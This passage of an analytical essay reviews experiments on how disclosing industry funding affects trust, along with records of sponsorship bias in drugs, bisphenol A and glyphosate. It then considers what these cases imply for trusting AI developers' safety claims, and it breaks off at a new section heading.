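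The design produced 27 abstracts. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones*, which quotes the methods, explains that each doctor read three abstracts, which together covered every level of rigour and every type of disclosure. When the funder was a company, the abstract also disclosed the lead author's financial involvement in that company.

Kesselheim reported the results as odds ratios, in which 1 means no difference. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were 0.68 times as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the abstract named no funder, and 0.52 times as high as when the NIH had paid. The second ratio means that if half the doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, about a third would do so after an identical trial funded by a company. Doctors also rated company trials as less rigorous than trials with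 no named funder (0.63) and had less confidence in their results (0.71).

Some of the gap between the company and the NIH reflects admiration for the NIH. NEJM Clinician noted that doctors had the most confidence in trials with NIH funding. Dividing one odds ratio by the other suggests that naming the NIH raised the odds of prescribing by about 30% compared with naming no funder, which accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap. So an experiment that compares a company only with a respected public body will overstate how much people discount the company.

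The quality of the trial mattered more than the funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were almost five times as high after a high-rigour trial as after a low-rigour one. But the doctors discounted company-funded trials by a similar amount at every level of rigour, which prompted Drazen to write "Believe the Data". That discount would be hard to justify if the doctors had feared only sloppy methods, since the abstracts described the methods. It makes more sense if they feared selective reporting.

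General hostility to drug companies is an unlikely explanation. According to MDedge's *Just Say No to Industry-Sponsored Studies?*, 76% of the participants had received industry support themselves.

Two later experiments found no clear effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes in the interpretation*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) analysed responses from 393 Dutch psychiatrists. Each had read one abstract about an invented antipsychotic that either outperformed an established drug or matched it but had worse side effects. Half the versions disclosed a company grant and a consultancy held by the second author. Readers rated the abstract's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

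When the researchers asked the psychiatrists afterwards how far they agreed that a company can influence a study's results, the average score was 8.0 out of 10. Yet the disclosure had no more effect on those who agreed most strongly than on the rest. Surveys of trust in AI companies may therefore not predict how people judge a particular document, because a person can tell a pollster that companies are untrustworthy and then fail to apply that opinion when reading one.

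The psychiatrists rated the unfavourable trial higher (5.10) than the favourable one (4.29). If they had been thinking about this funder's motive, they should have given the most extra credit to an unfavourable trial that the drug's maker had paid for, as Walster's participants gave extra credit to the criminal. But their preference for the unfavourable result was about the same with and without the disclosure. Perhaps they were wary of good news about new drugs whoever had paid for it, or assumed that a company had paid in every case. Tijdink and colleagues also point out that the side effects differed between the two versions and may have made the unfavourable trial more realistic.

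Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, took 75 real abstracts of company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions, and removed the names of the drugs and authors. They showed each of 354 French general practitioners one abstract in one of three versions. Average confidence in the conclusions was 3.6 out of 10 when the abstract mentioned neither funding nor conflicts of interest, 3.8 when it named the company that paid, and 3.2 when it also listed the authors' ties to the company. None of these differences was statistically significant. The largest effect was on the perceived benefit of the treatment, which fell from 5.0 to 4.1 when readers saw both disclosures, but this also narrowly missed significance.

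*Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011) reports the most dramatic result, from a small experiment with 50 clinicians at an American hospital, 20 of them physicians. They read about a professor's study of a fictional antidepressant for children. In one version, the professor had public funding, took no money from industry and wrote the paper with colleagues. In the other, he received about $100,000 a year from the manufacturer, and an uncredited medical writer wrote the paper. Credibility averaged 24.2 out of 35 in the first version and 14.7 in the second. None of the ten physicians who read the second version would have recommended the drug for a child they cared about.

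Lacasse and Leo acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of the payments from those of the ghostwriting. This matters a lot for the motive account, because a payment gives the professor a reason to mislead people, but he has already misled them by putting his name on someone else's paper. Readers who learn of the ghostwriting are reacting to misconduct as well as to an incentive. Both researchers belonged to a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion, though their experiment is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

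### Why the results differ

The table puts these results on a common scale by giving differences in ratings in standard deviations and converting Kesselheim's odds ratio with a standard approximation. The intervals show the range of effects reasonably compatible with each result.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in confidence or credibility | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim, 269 US internists | Company funding and lead author's financial tie, against no named funder | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
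| Tijdink and colleagues, 393 Dutch psychiatrists | Company grant and second author's consultancy, against no disclosure | −0.06 | −0.25 to +0.15 |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues, 236 of the 354 French doctors | Company funding, against no disclosure | +0.08 | −0.23 to +0.38 |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues, 236 of the 354 French doctors | Company funding and authors' ties, against no disclosure | −0.15 | −0.49 to +0.15 |
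| Lacasse and Leo, 50 US clinicians | Payments and ghostwriting, against public funding | −1.4 | Not calculated |

The experiments on ordinary disclosure disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a small true effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation, would fit all of their results. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues designed their trial to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed one this size. The Dutch and French results are therefore evidence against a large discount for company funding, but not against the modest one that Kesselheim found.

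The ghostwriting experiment does differ, probably mainly because its cue was stronger. Lacasse and Leo put the conflicts before the clinical details, gave a dollar figure and described what the company had done. In the Dutch abstracts, the funding statement was a line at the bottom. Tijdink and colleagues accept that some psychiatrists may not have noticed it, although all seven who tested the abstract beforehand did. The authors' role may matter too. Lacasse and Leo cite an earlier experiment in which readers of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found a paper less believable when its authors were drug company employees.

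Readers also make assumptions about who funded a study when its abstract doesn't say. Tijdink and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists may assume a company paid for any trial of a new antipsychotic. If so, the disclosure gave them no new information, and both groups had the same funder in mind. The two larger effects come from comparisons, Kesselheim's with the NIH and Lacasse and Leo's, in which readers learned that somebody else had paid. Similarly, everyone who opens Anthropic's system card knows that Anthropic wrote it, so adding a reminder would be a poor test of whether the company's identity matters. Putting another organization's name on the same text would be a better test.

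Participants' knowledge of the experiment may also have played a part. According to an NEJM blog post, the doctors in Kesselheim's study knew that the trials were invented and that the research was about funding disclosure, so some may have expressed the scepticism they thought a good doctor should have. The Dutch and French participants did not know what the researchers were varying.

A doctor's specialty may also matter. Tijdink and colleagues raise the possibility that internists are more critical of industry than psychiatrists are, but there is little evidence for this. Within the Dutch sample, psychiatrists with research experience gave credibility ratings 0.6 points lower, and those who had recently met a drug company's representative gave ratings 0.6 points higher. But these differences appeared whether or not the abstract disclosed company funding, and the researchers did not assign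 anyone to meet a representative.

### Adding respectable partners to a company

AI companies increasingly publish safety claims alongside findings from outside bodies, which raises the question of whether a respected partner makes up for a commercial one. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested this for food research. Each participant read about a proposed study by one or more of four partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit. There were 15 possible combinations.

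The first experiment, with 526 American adults, was about the harms of trans fats. The second, with 627, was about the possible benefits of new genetically modified grains. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how fairly they expected the partners to conduct the research. Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the nonprofit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. The university's effect was positive but too small to distinguish from chance (0.21 and 0.18), and the government agency's was almost zero.

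The other partners only partly offset the company's negative effect. By these estimates, the nonprofit offset less than half of it, and all three partners together offset about 65% in the first experiment and 58% in the second. In the trans fats experiment, Kellogg's scored 3.64 alone. Its highest score was 4.82, when it worked with both the university and the nonprofit. Every partnership without Kellogg's scored above 4.82.

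The company did slightly better in the grain experiment, where Kellogg's with all three partners scored 4.80, just ahead of the government agency and the nonprofit without Kellogg's. But only 26 to 50 people judged each combination, so small differences between partnerships mean little. Besley and colleagues found little sign that any combination did better or worse than the separate effects of its members would predict.

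People were also less willing to use the results, for instance in choosing their diet, when Kellogg's took part. Willingness fell by about 0.7 points in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second, and the drop in perceived fairness accounted for nearly all of this. That fits the motive account, since people rated fairness partly by judging whether the partners would hide inconvenient findings or work to avoid bias. But they also judged whether the partners would slant the research "to favor industry needs", which is bound to lower the fairness rating of a partnership that includes industry. Besley and colleagues caution that their analysis cannot prove that perceived fairness caused people's willingness to use the results.

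Their third study offers more direct evidence about motive because it asked 222 people for their reasons. Of those shown a partnership that included Kellogg's, 69% described the company as a problem, often mentioning profit or a vested interest, and 30% thought the other partners might keep it in check. One participant was reminded of the tobacco industry. The researchers had chosen Kellogg's after students in a pre-test viewed it more favourably than similar companies, so it was not a notorious firm that would easily provoke such reactions.

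The company's effect on perceived fairness was around 0.7 standard deviations in the first experiment, several times larger than the effect of disclosure on doctors. Besley and colleagues excluded anyone who could not name the partners, so everyone they analysed had noticed the cue. Their participants also had no methods or results to read, so they could judge the research only by the names attached to it. Chaiken found that people highly involved in an issue were swayed by the number of arguments but not by the speaker's likability. A member of the public who hears a one-sentence safety claim on the news is much like Besley's participants, while a specialist reading a full system card is more like Kesselheim's doctors.

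In a study by Christine Critchley (2008), members of the Australian public read about stem cell scientists working in either a public or a private setting, and trusted the private scientists less. The motives people attributed to the scientists helped explain the difference. This is some of the better evidence for the motive account, but Critchley randomly assigned only the setting, not the motives. Some people may therefore have distrusted private science first and then supplied a selfish motive to justify it.

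### Descriptions of AI companies

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) applied a similar method to AI. The study described imaginary companies by five features, each with three possible levels, giving 243 possible companies. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore each graded their trust in 40 of these companies, and the main analysis used each person's last 27 grades. The table shows how many points each level added to a company's grade, compared with the worst level of the same feature.

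| Feature | Intermediate description | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Selective explanations of how the technology works: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Foresees benefits to society but ignores customers' feedback: +0.69 | Foresees benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | Follows national standards: +0.47 | Follows international standards: +0.62 |
| Data | Large amount from public sources: +0.43 | Limited amount designed for the task: +0.02 |
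| Reliability | Works in certain complex environments: +0.12 | Works in a variety of complex environments: +0.14 |

Transparency and benevolence mattered far more than technical performance. When participants chose between two companies that each had one outstanding feature, they picked the transparent company 72% of the time, the benevolent one 65% and the reliable one 38%. A company that was both transparent and benevolent scored about 0.4 points higher than the separate effects of the two features added together. Participants were not told that the explanations were understandable, so Prissé and colleagues suggest that people value a company's willingness to explain itself in public, perhaps because they expect others to check.

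The ranking depends partly on how the researchers wrote the descriptions. The contrast between "no explanations" and "full explanations" is stark, whereas even the least reliable company still performed its tasks in standard environments. A company whose product regularly failed would presumably have lost more trust. The best description of data mentioned a "limited amount", which many people would take as a weakness.

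As with the industries in Verasight's survey, trust varied widely among companies that all presumably wanted to make money. This variation is weak evidence about whether the profit motive lowers trust, because every developer in the experiment was a company and no description mentioned what it stood to gain. Benevolence here meant anticipating benefits and listening to customers, which a profitable firm might do for selfish reasons. Participants also rated companies in general and did not read a safety claim, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have believed one.

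None of these experiments tested the same AI safety claim with different kinds of developer named as its source. Prissé and colleagues note that governments and universities, as well as companies, design AI, and wrote that no study had focused specifically on how an organisation's reputation affects public trust in AI. Applying the results on drugs and food to AI therefore takes some guesswork, especially because doctors know far more about clinical trials than most people know about tests for misalignment.

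The missing experiment would not be difficult to run, though it would have to be fairly large. Researchers could show readers Anthropic's statement that the risk of catastrophic harm is low and attribute it to a company, a university, a government or a nonprofit, describing each as the model's developer so that the role stayed the same. Other readers would see a warning attributed to one of the same four sources. If motive is what matters, readers should believe the company less than the other sources when it reassures them, but that gap should shrink or even reverse when it warns them. If people dislike AI companies in general, they should believe the company less in both cases. Detecting an effect as small as Kesselheim's would take about 400 people for each version, or 3,200 for all eight.

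## Whether industry safety claims earned distrust in drugs and chemicals

The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment gave a drug trial less weight when a company had paid for it. Whether this improved their judgment depends on how often company-funded trials mislead, which the experiment could not show because its drugs were invented. For real drugs and chemicals, a long record of makers' claims can be compared with studies by people with nothing to sell. The comparison gives some idea of how much more readily an interested party reports good news, which people hearing AI developers' safety claims have to guess.

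### Drug trials paid for by their makers

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to favour the interested party that paid for them. The standard estimate for medicine comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which pools medical research. The review covers 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers included more than 8,000 trials.

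Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 60% of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80% of the sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

A ratio of 1.34 justifies some discounting of sponsored studies, but dismissing them entirely can be a bigger mistake than trusting them fully. Suppose, using invented but not outlandish rates, that half of new drugs work and that independent studies favour 80% of those that do and 30% of those that don't. A favourable independent study then raises belief that a drug works from 50% to 73%. Sponsored studies would produce the ratio of 1.34 if they favoured 95% of the drugs that work and 52% of those that don't, and a favourable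 one would then raise belief to 65%. A reader who treated it as independent would be about eight points too confident, while one who ignored it would stay at 50%, which is 15 points too low.

Even the modest discount may be slightly too large, because companies presumably try to test drugs that are likely to work, which could explain some of the gap.

A bigger problem with applying the review to safety claims is that its evidence on harms is weak. The ratio for results on harms was 1.37, but it came from only four papers, and the plausible range ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Lundh and colleagues called this evidence very low in quality. The best evidence of sponsorship bias is therefore mostly about whether drugs work, and it leaves open whether companies also understate their drugs' harms.

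Individual cases suggest that industry safety claims have sometimes earned distrust. In 2000 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a Merck-funded trial of the company's painkiller Vioxx. The researchers stopped counting heart attacks a month before they stopped counting stomach problems, on which the drug did well. Three heart attacks among Vioxx patients occurred in that month, so the article reported 17 when the total was 20. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger to the heart. The next year the journal's editors, including Drazen, who later wrote "Believe the Data", published an expression of concern about the missing cases. The academic authors replied that they had followed a cut-off date set in advance.

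### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

Lundh and colleagues also found that ordinary measures of study quality couldn't explain the gap. Sponsored trials were no worse at assigning patients at random, concealing the assignments or following patients up, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin and colleagues, 2003) had already covered 30 earlier studies, none of which found that company trials used poorer methods. A reader who judged each trial only by its visible design would therefore have missed the bias, which counts heavily against Drazen's advice.

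Much of the bias seems to come from choices made before a trial starts. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, published by Stephan Heres and colleagues in 2006, examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the 33 company-sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. The title describes an impossible ranking, so companies backing better drugs can't explain these results. A company can tilt a comparison by giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose, or by choosing patients who suit its own drug.

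Companies can also decide which trials the public sees. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had received every trial. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative. A doctor who read every article would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

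Those 11 articles point to another mechanism, the wording of the conclusions. Lundh and colleagues found that a study's conclusions agreed with its own results less often when a company had sponsored it (a ratio of 0.83). This bias is the easiest to deal with because readers can skip the conclusion and check the results, which they can't do when a trial is unpublished.

### Bisphenol A

Makers of industrial chemicals have had more freedom than drug companies to decide how to test their products, and study results can differ far more by funder. Bisphenol A, used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. In *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A Shows the Need for a New Risk Assessment* (2005), Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes sorted 115 low-dose animal studies by funding source. Of the 104 government-funded studies,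 94 reported a significant effect, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did.

Someone who knew only who funded each study could have correctly guessed the results of 105 of the 115. All 11 industry studies found no effects, so if the effects were real, an industry study that found none provided almost no evidence of safety. Eleven studies is a small sample, but even with a generous allowance for chance, the true rate at which industry studies found effects would be below 30%.

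Vom Saal and Hughes partly explained this by pointing out that many of the studies that found no effect had used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen. A toxicologist might have noticed that in the methods section, but few other people would have.

The government-funded studies may still have been wrong. Academics find it easier to publish an effect than the lack of one, an effect on an animal's tissue may do no harm, and vom Saal had a reputation at stake because he had reported some of the earliest low-dose effects. The disagreement also continued when there was no difference in funding. In CLARITY-BPA, a later programme, FDA scientists and university laboratories studied rats from the same publicly funded experiment. The FDA concluded in 2018 that the results supported the chemical's approved uses, while several of the university teams reported effects at low doses.

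Regulators have since disagreed too, though none of them sells plastic. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute objected to the method and proposed a limit about 1,000 times higher than the new one. Someone who discounted the industry's studies in 2005 would have avoided unreliable reassurance, but still wouldn't have known how dangerous bisphenol A was.

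### Glyphosate and the hidden author

People can discount a safety claim because of who funded it only if they know who the funder is. They often didn't know who had funded claims about glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup.

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) maintains that it is unlikely to cause cancer in people, and European regulators have also declined to call it a carcinogen. The agencies disagree partly because the cancer agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, whereas the EPA has to decide whether people face a danger from the way it is used. But the European Chemicals Agency also judges a substance's hazard regardless of how it is used, and it did not classify glyphosate as a carcinogen.

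The EPA and the cancer agency also relied on different studies of whether glyphosate damages genes. Charles Benbrook (2019), who has testified for people suing over Roundup, found that the EPA had relied mostly on unpublished studies commissioned by manufacturers, 99% of which found no damage. The cancer agency had relied mostly on published research, and 70% of those studies found some damage. This pattern looks a lot like the one for bisphenol A, though defenders of the regulators can reply that the company studies follow standard protocols and that journals prefer positive findings.

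In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* concluding that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Williams worked at a medical college, Kroes at a Dutch university and Munro at a consultancy, and for years their review looked neutral. In 2017 a lawsuit brought out internal emails from Monsanto, which developed Roundup. In one, an employee suggested that the company write a new paper and have outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak", adding that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way. According to the historian Naomi Oreskes and her colleague Alexander Kaurov, writing in Undark (2025), a Monsanto employee had hoped the review would become the standard reference on the subject.

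Industry safety claims more or less earned distrust. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the ghostwritten review was among the top 0.1% most cited articles on glyphosate, and that it was still cited uncritically after emails revealed the ghostwriting. Kaurov and Oreskes asked for its retraction in July 2025, and the journal retracted it late that year. The editor, Martin van den Berg, objected mainly to the unacknowledged writing by Monsanto's staff. He also criticised the review's reliance on the company's unpublished cancer studies when others existed. The retraction notice, quoted by Nestle (2026), also raised the possibility of undisclosed payments.

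Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, points out that the review's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists, and Williams's college found no evidence that he had broken its rules on ghostwriting. An alert reader might have noticed the acknowledgements, but anyone who judged the review by its authors' employers, as readers usually do, would have trusted it more than a company document. That was presumably why the authors were recruited. There may be many more papers like it. The statistician John Ioannidis told AFP, in a story carried by TerraDaily, that such papers are hard to find without litigation.

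### What the retraction proves about glyphosate

The retraction is strong evidence about Monsanto's conduct but weak evidence about whether glyphosate causes cancer, a question on which Van den Berg took no position. Sixty-six researchers argue in an editorial, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), that he should reverse his decision because he identified no scientific flaw. They add that regulators who saw the studies missing from the review reached similar conclusions.

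The argument about regulators is good, but some of the editorial's other evidence is less independent than it looks. Borgert and colleagues cite a 2015 review led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim, who also signed the editorial. One of Greim's co-authors was a Monsanto employee and was identified as one. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported that the publisher is investigating that review and a 2013 paper. Both papers' authors stand by their work, and Bayer calls the allegations "absurd". The editorial also relies on a 2016 expert-panel review led by Williams, which was later corrected.

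A reader who became more confident in glyphosate's safety because of the 2000 review should give up that added confidence. Whether the reader should become even less confident than before the review depends on how much more likely a company is to ghostwrite a review when its product is dangerous. A company with a safe and very profitable weedkiller also has plenty of reason to want friendly reviews. Suppose the reader was 70% confident of safety before seeing the review, and thinks a company like Monsanto would ghostwrite reviews for half of its safe products and 80% of its dangerous ones. Learning about the ghostwriting should then lower the reader's confidence from 70% to 59%.

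The EPA told The New Lede that its updated assessment will not rely on the retracted article (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). The agency expected to finish early in 2027, Neeley (2026) reported in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*. The outcome matters because a 7–2 US Supreme Court ruling rested on the EPA's finding, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bayer/Monsanto Wins Roundup Case as Supreme Court Blocks Suit* (2026). The June 2026 ruling blocked thousands of lawsuits that accused Roundup's maker of failing to warn users about cancer, Whitehurst and Lieb (2026) reported in *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*.

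The people who warn about glyphosate have their own interests. One of the researchers who pressed for the new investigations has been a paid expert for plaintiffs. Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026) reported that in November 2026, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health published reviews linking glyphosate-based weedkillers to blood cancers in people and glyphosate itself to tumours in animals. The institutes are part of the department run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has campaigned against glyphosate for years and has directed money to research on it. SEJ's *RFK Jr. Ally Says New Glyphosate Study 'Backs EPA Into A Corner'* (2026) describes Kennedy and an ally as trying to force the EPA to regulate a pesticide that the president has protected. Two parts of the same government therefore lean in opposite directions, so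 trusting the government doesn't settle whether glyphosate is safe.

The blogger Health Nerd (2026) points out in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* that the reviews contain no new data. The two studies of people that the reviewers rated most highly found no link with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, the cancer at issue in most of the lawsuits. In their summary, the reviewers concluded only that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", with effects that were generally small and that some studies did not reproduce. This conclusion is much more cautious than the headlines and more cautious than Kennedy.

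### Looking caring and being careful

If people could tell which companies to believe, they would not need to discount every company's safety claims. In *The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication* (1997), Richard Peters, Vincent Covello and David McCallum used American survey data to study trust in industry, government and citizen groups on environmental risks. They found that trust depended on perceived knowledge and expertise, openness and honesty, and concern and care.

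Trust in industry depended most on whether it seemed to care, trust in government on whether it seemed committed, and trust in citizen groups on whether they seemed knowledgeable. In each case, the gain came from defying a stereotype, since people tend to think of companies as callous, officials as half-hearted and activists as ill-informed. Walster's participants likewise found the criminal more believable when he argued for stronger courts. This evidence is weaker than Walster's, though, because people who already trusted a company may have described it as caring for that reason.

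Companies can also advertise that they care. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry set up the Responsible Care programme, whose members promised to improve their record on health, safety and the environment. Its promoters invited the public to monitor the industry instead of taking its word.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, cut their pollution faster than non-members. They took the emissions that American factories must report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry. Across 3,606 factories between 1987 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more than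 others in their sector had also been more likely to join, so membership was, if anything, a reason for suspicion at the start. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, which let firms benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much to earn it.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found something similar over a longer period: members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. But their companion study found that membership substantially reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the company that suffers it, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a company's promise is more believable when breaking it would hurt the company itself.

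### What changed drug claims

Governments and journals made it harder for drug companies to mislead people about test results, though the companies were no less interested in selling drugs. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required manufacturers to prove that their drugs work.

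This arrangement matters because the FDA sees the data and can run its own analysis. A company cannot meet the legal standard by submitting only the trials it likes. Turner's study of antidepressants was possible only because the FDA had a complete set of trials. But the FDA's access did little for doctors who relied on journals, because most readers did not know about the failed trials.

Registration dealt with part of that problem. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not entered in a public register before enrolling patients, and a 2007 US law required many companies to post their results. Readers can see from a register how many trials exist, which is the number a buyer needs in Milgrom's model of disclosure. When Turner and colleagues (2022) repeated their study with four newer antidepressants, seven of the 15 negative trials had been published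 plainly as negative, a big improvement on three out of 36 in the original study. Six of the 15 were still unpublished.

Registration seems to have restrained publicly funded scientists as well. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large heart and lung trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Afterwards, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Better standard treatment may have made it harder to show that new treatments helped, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Still, researchers with no drug to sell also seem to have been picking their best results, which a reader who distrusted only companies would have missed.

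*Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a commentary on an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, notes that bias can remain in a registered trial's design, choice of patients and analysis. The review's 2017 edition covers papers only up to early 2015, and many of the trials in them must have predated registration, so today's ratio could be lower than 1.34.

### When distrust was the mistake

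Vaccine makers have as strong a commercial motive as other drug companies, but people who dismissed their claims for that reason have often been wrong. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children, suggesting a link between autism and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Vaccination rates in England fell from about 92% to 80% over the next few years, and measles came back. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that the vaccine did not increase the risk of autism.

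In this case, the hidden funding supported the warning. The journalist Brian Deer revealed that lawyers preparing to sue the vaccine's makers had paid Wakefield more than £400,000, which Wakefield had not disclosed to *The Lancet*'s readers. Parents who trusted a hospital doctor over a drug company because he seemed independent would have been misled in the same way as readers of the ghostwritten glyphosate review. Strictly discounting studies by funder would also count slightly against the Danish study, because a foundation that controls a drug company helped pay for it.

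The COVID-19 vaccines are a cleaner test of a company's claims. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech reported that their vaccine was 95% effective at preventing illness, based on a trial they had run themselves. Israeli and American researchers then compared nearly 600,000 vaccinated people with as many similar unvaccinated ones, and in early 2021 estimated its effectiveness at 94%. The health research organisation KFF later estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 American deaths between June 2021 and March 2022. That figure gives an idea of how much harm rejecting a true assurance can do, though many of those people will have had reasons other than the company's profits for staying unvaccinated.

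By then there was less reason to discount the company's claims than in 1950. Pfizer had registered the trial and published its plan before the results came in, an outside board monitored the data, and the FDA analyzed the data itself. People who dismissed the claims because Pfizer was selling the product were right about its motive but ignored these checks.

A company's honesty about a risk can also damage trust. In November 2017 the French company Sanofi announced that its dengue vaccine could make the disease worse in people who had never had it. More than 800,000 Filipino children had already received the vaccine. Heidi Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018. The question was about vaccines in general, most of which had nothing to do with Sanofi's discovery. In theory, the announcement should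 have made Sanofi more credible because it went against the company's interest. But listeners may treat an admission as evidence about a whole industry, and an AI company that reports a dangerous flaw could see the same effect.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

As with drugs and chemicals, the seller of an AI system runs most of the safety tests and writes the summary. But AI safety claims differ in several ways that affect how useful the record of those industries is for judging them.

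| | Drugs | Industrial chemicals | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the product stays the same | Decades | Decades | Often months |
| Measure of harm | Deaths, illnesses and side effects in patients | Tumours and other effects, mostly in animals | No agreed measure for catastrophic risk |
| Who can test it | Companies, universities and public bodies | Anyone with a laboratory | Outsiders can query released models; developers usually control deeper access |
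| Who sees the full results | Regulators, before sale | Regulators see some studies | Mainly the developer |

Speed may matter most. Monsanto's part in the glyphosate review took 17 years to come out, and the journal took another eight to retract the review. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026. If a claim about one of these models were misleading, most customers could have moved on to another model by the time outsiders found out. The discovery would then be useful mainly as evidence about the company.

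It is hard to say that a claim about AI risk was wrong when there is no settled way to measure that risk. Merck's critics could count heart attacks, but no comparable count is available to someone who doubts that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is "low". Counting unauthorised actions in tests and in real use is a start.

The most important difference between AI and chemicals is how much access outsiders have to the product. Vom Saal did not need a manufacturer's permission to feed bisphenol A to mice, which is why there were 104 government-funded studies to compare with the industry's 11. Outsiders can similarly test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But they usually can't examine a closed model's training records, or a version of it without safeguards, unless the developer agrees.

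These differences suggest that AI developers' assurances should be trusted less than a modern drug company's, because they are subject to fewer checks. The conditions are closer to those of the bisphenol A studies, where companies could choose their own tests without announcing them first. But AI companies' published results are not as one-sided as the 11 industry studies of bisphenol A. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, for example, included several unflattering findings. These are only modest evidence of candour, but they show that a company's tests do not always favour the company.

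Nobody can yet calculate how much to discount AI developers' safety claims. Lundh and colleagues could calculate their ratio because thousands of trials had non-industry sponsors, but outsiders have designed, funded and published hardly any pre-release tests of closed AI models without the developer's consent.

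## How AI companies' safety frameworks and proposed laws were received

AI companies mostly wrote their own rules, in the form of safety frameworks, whereas drug companies work under testing rules that governments and journals imposed on them. Anthropic has since tried to turn some of its ideas into federal law. Critics and supporters agree on much of what these documents contain, but not on why the companies wrote them.

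### From threshold to safeguard

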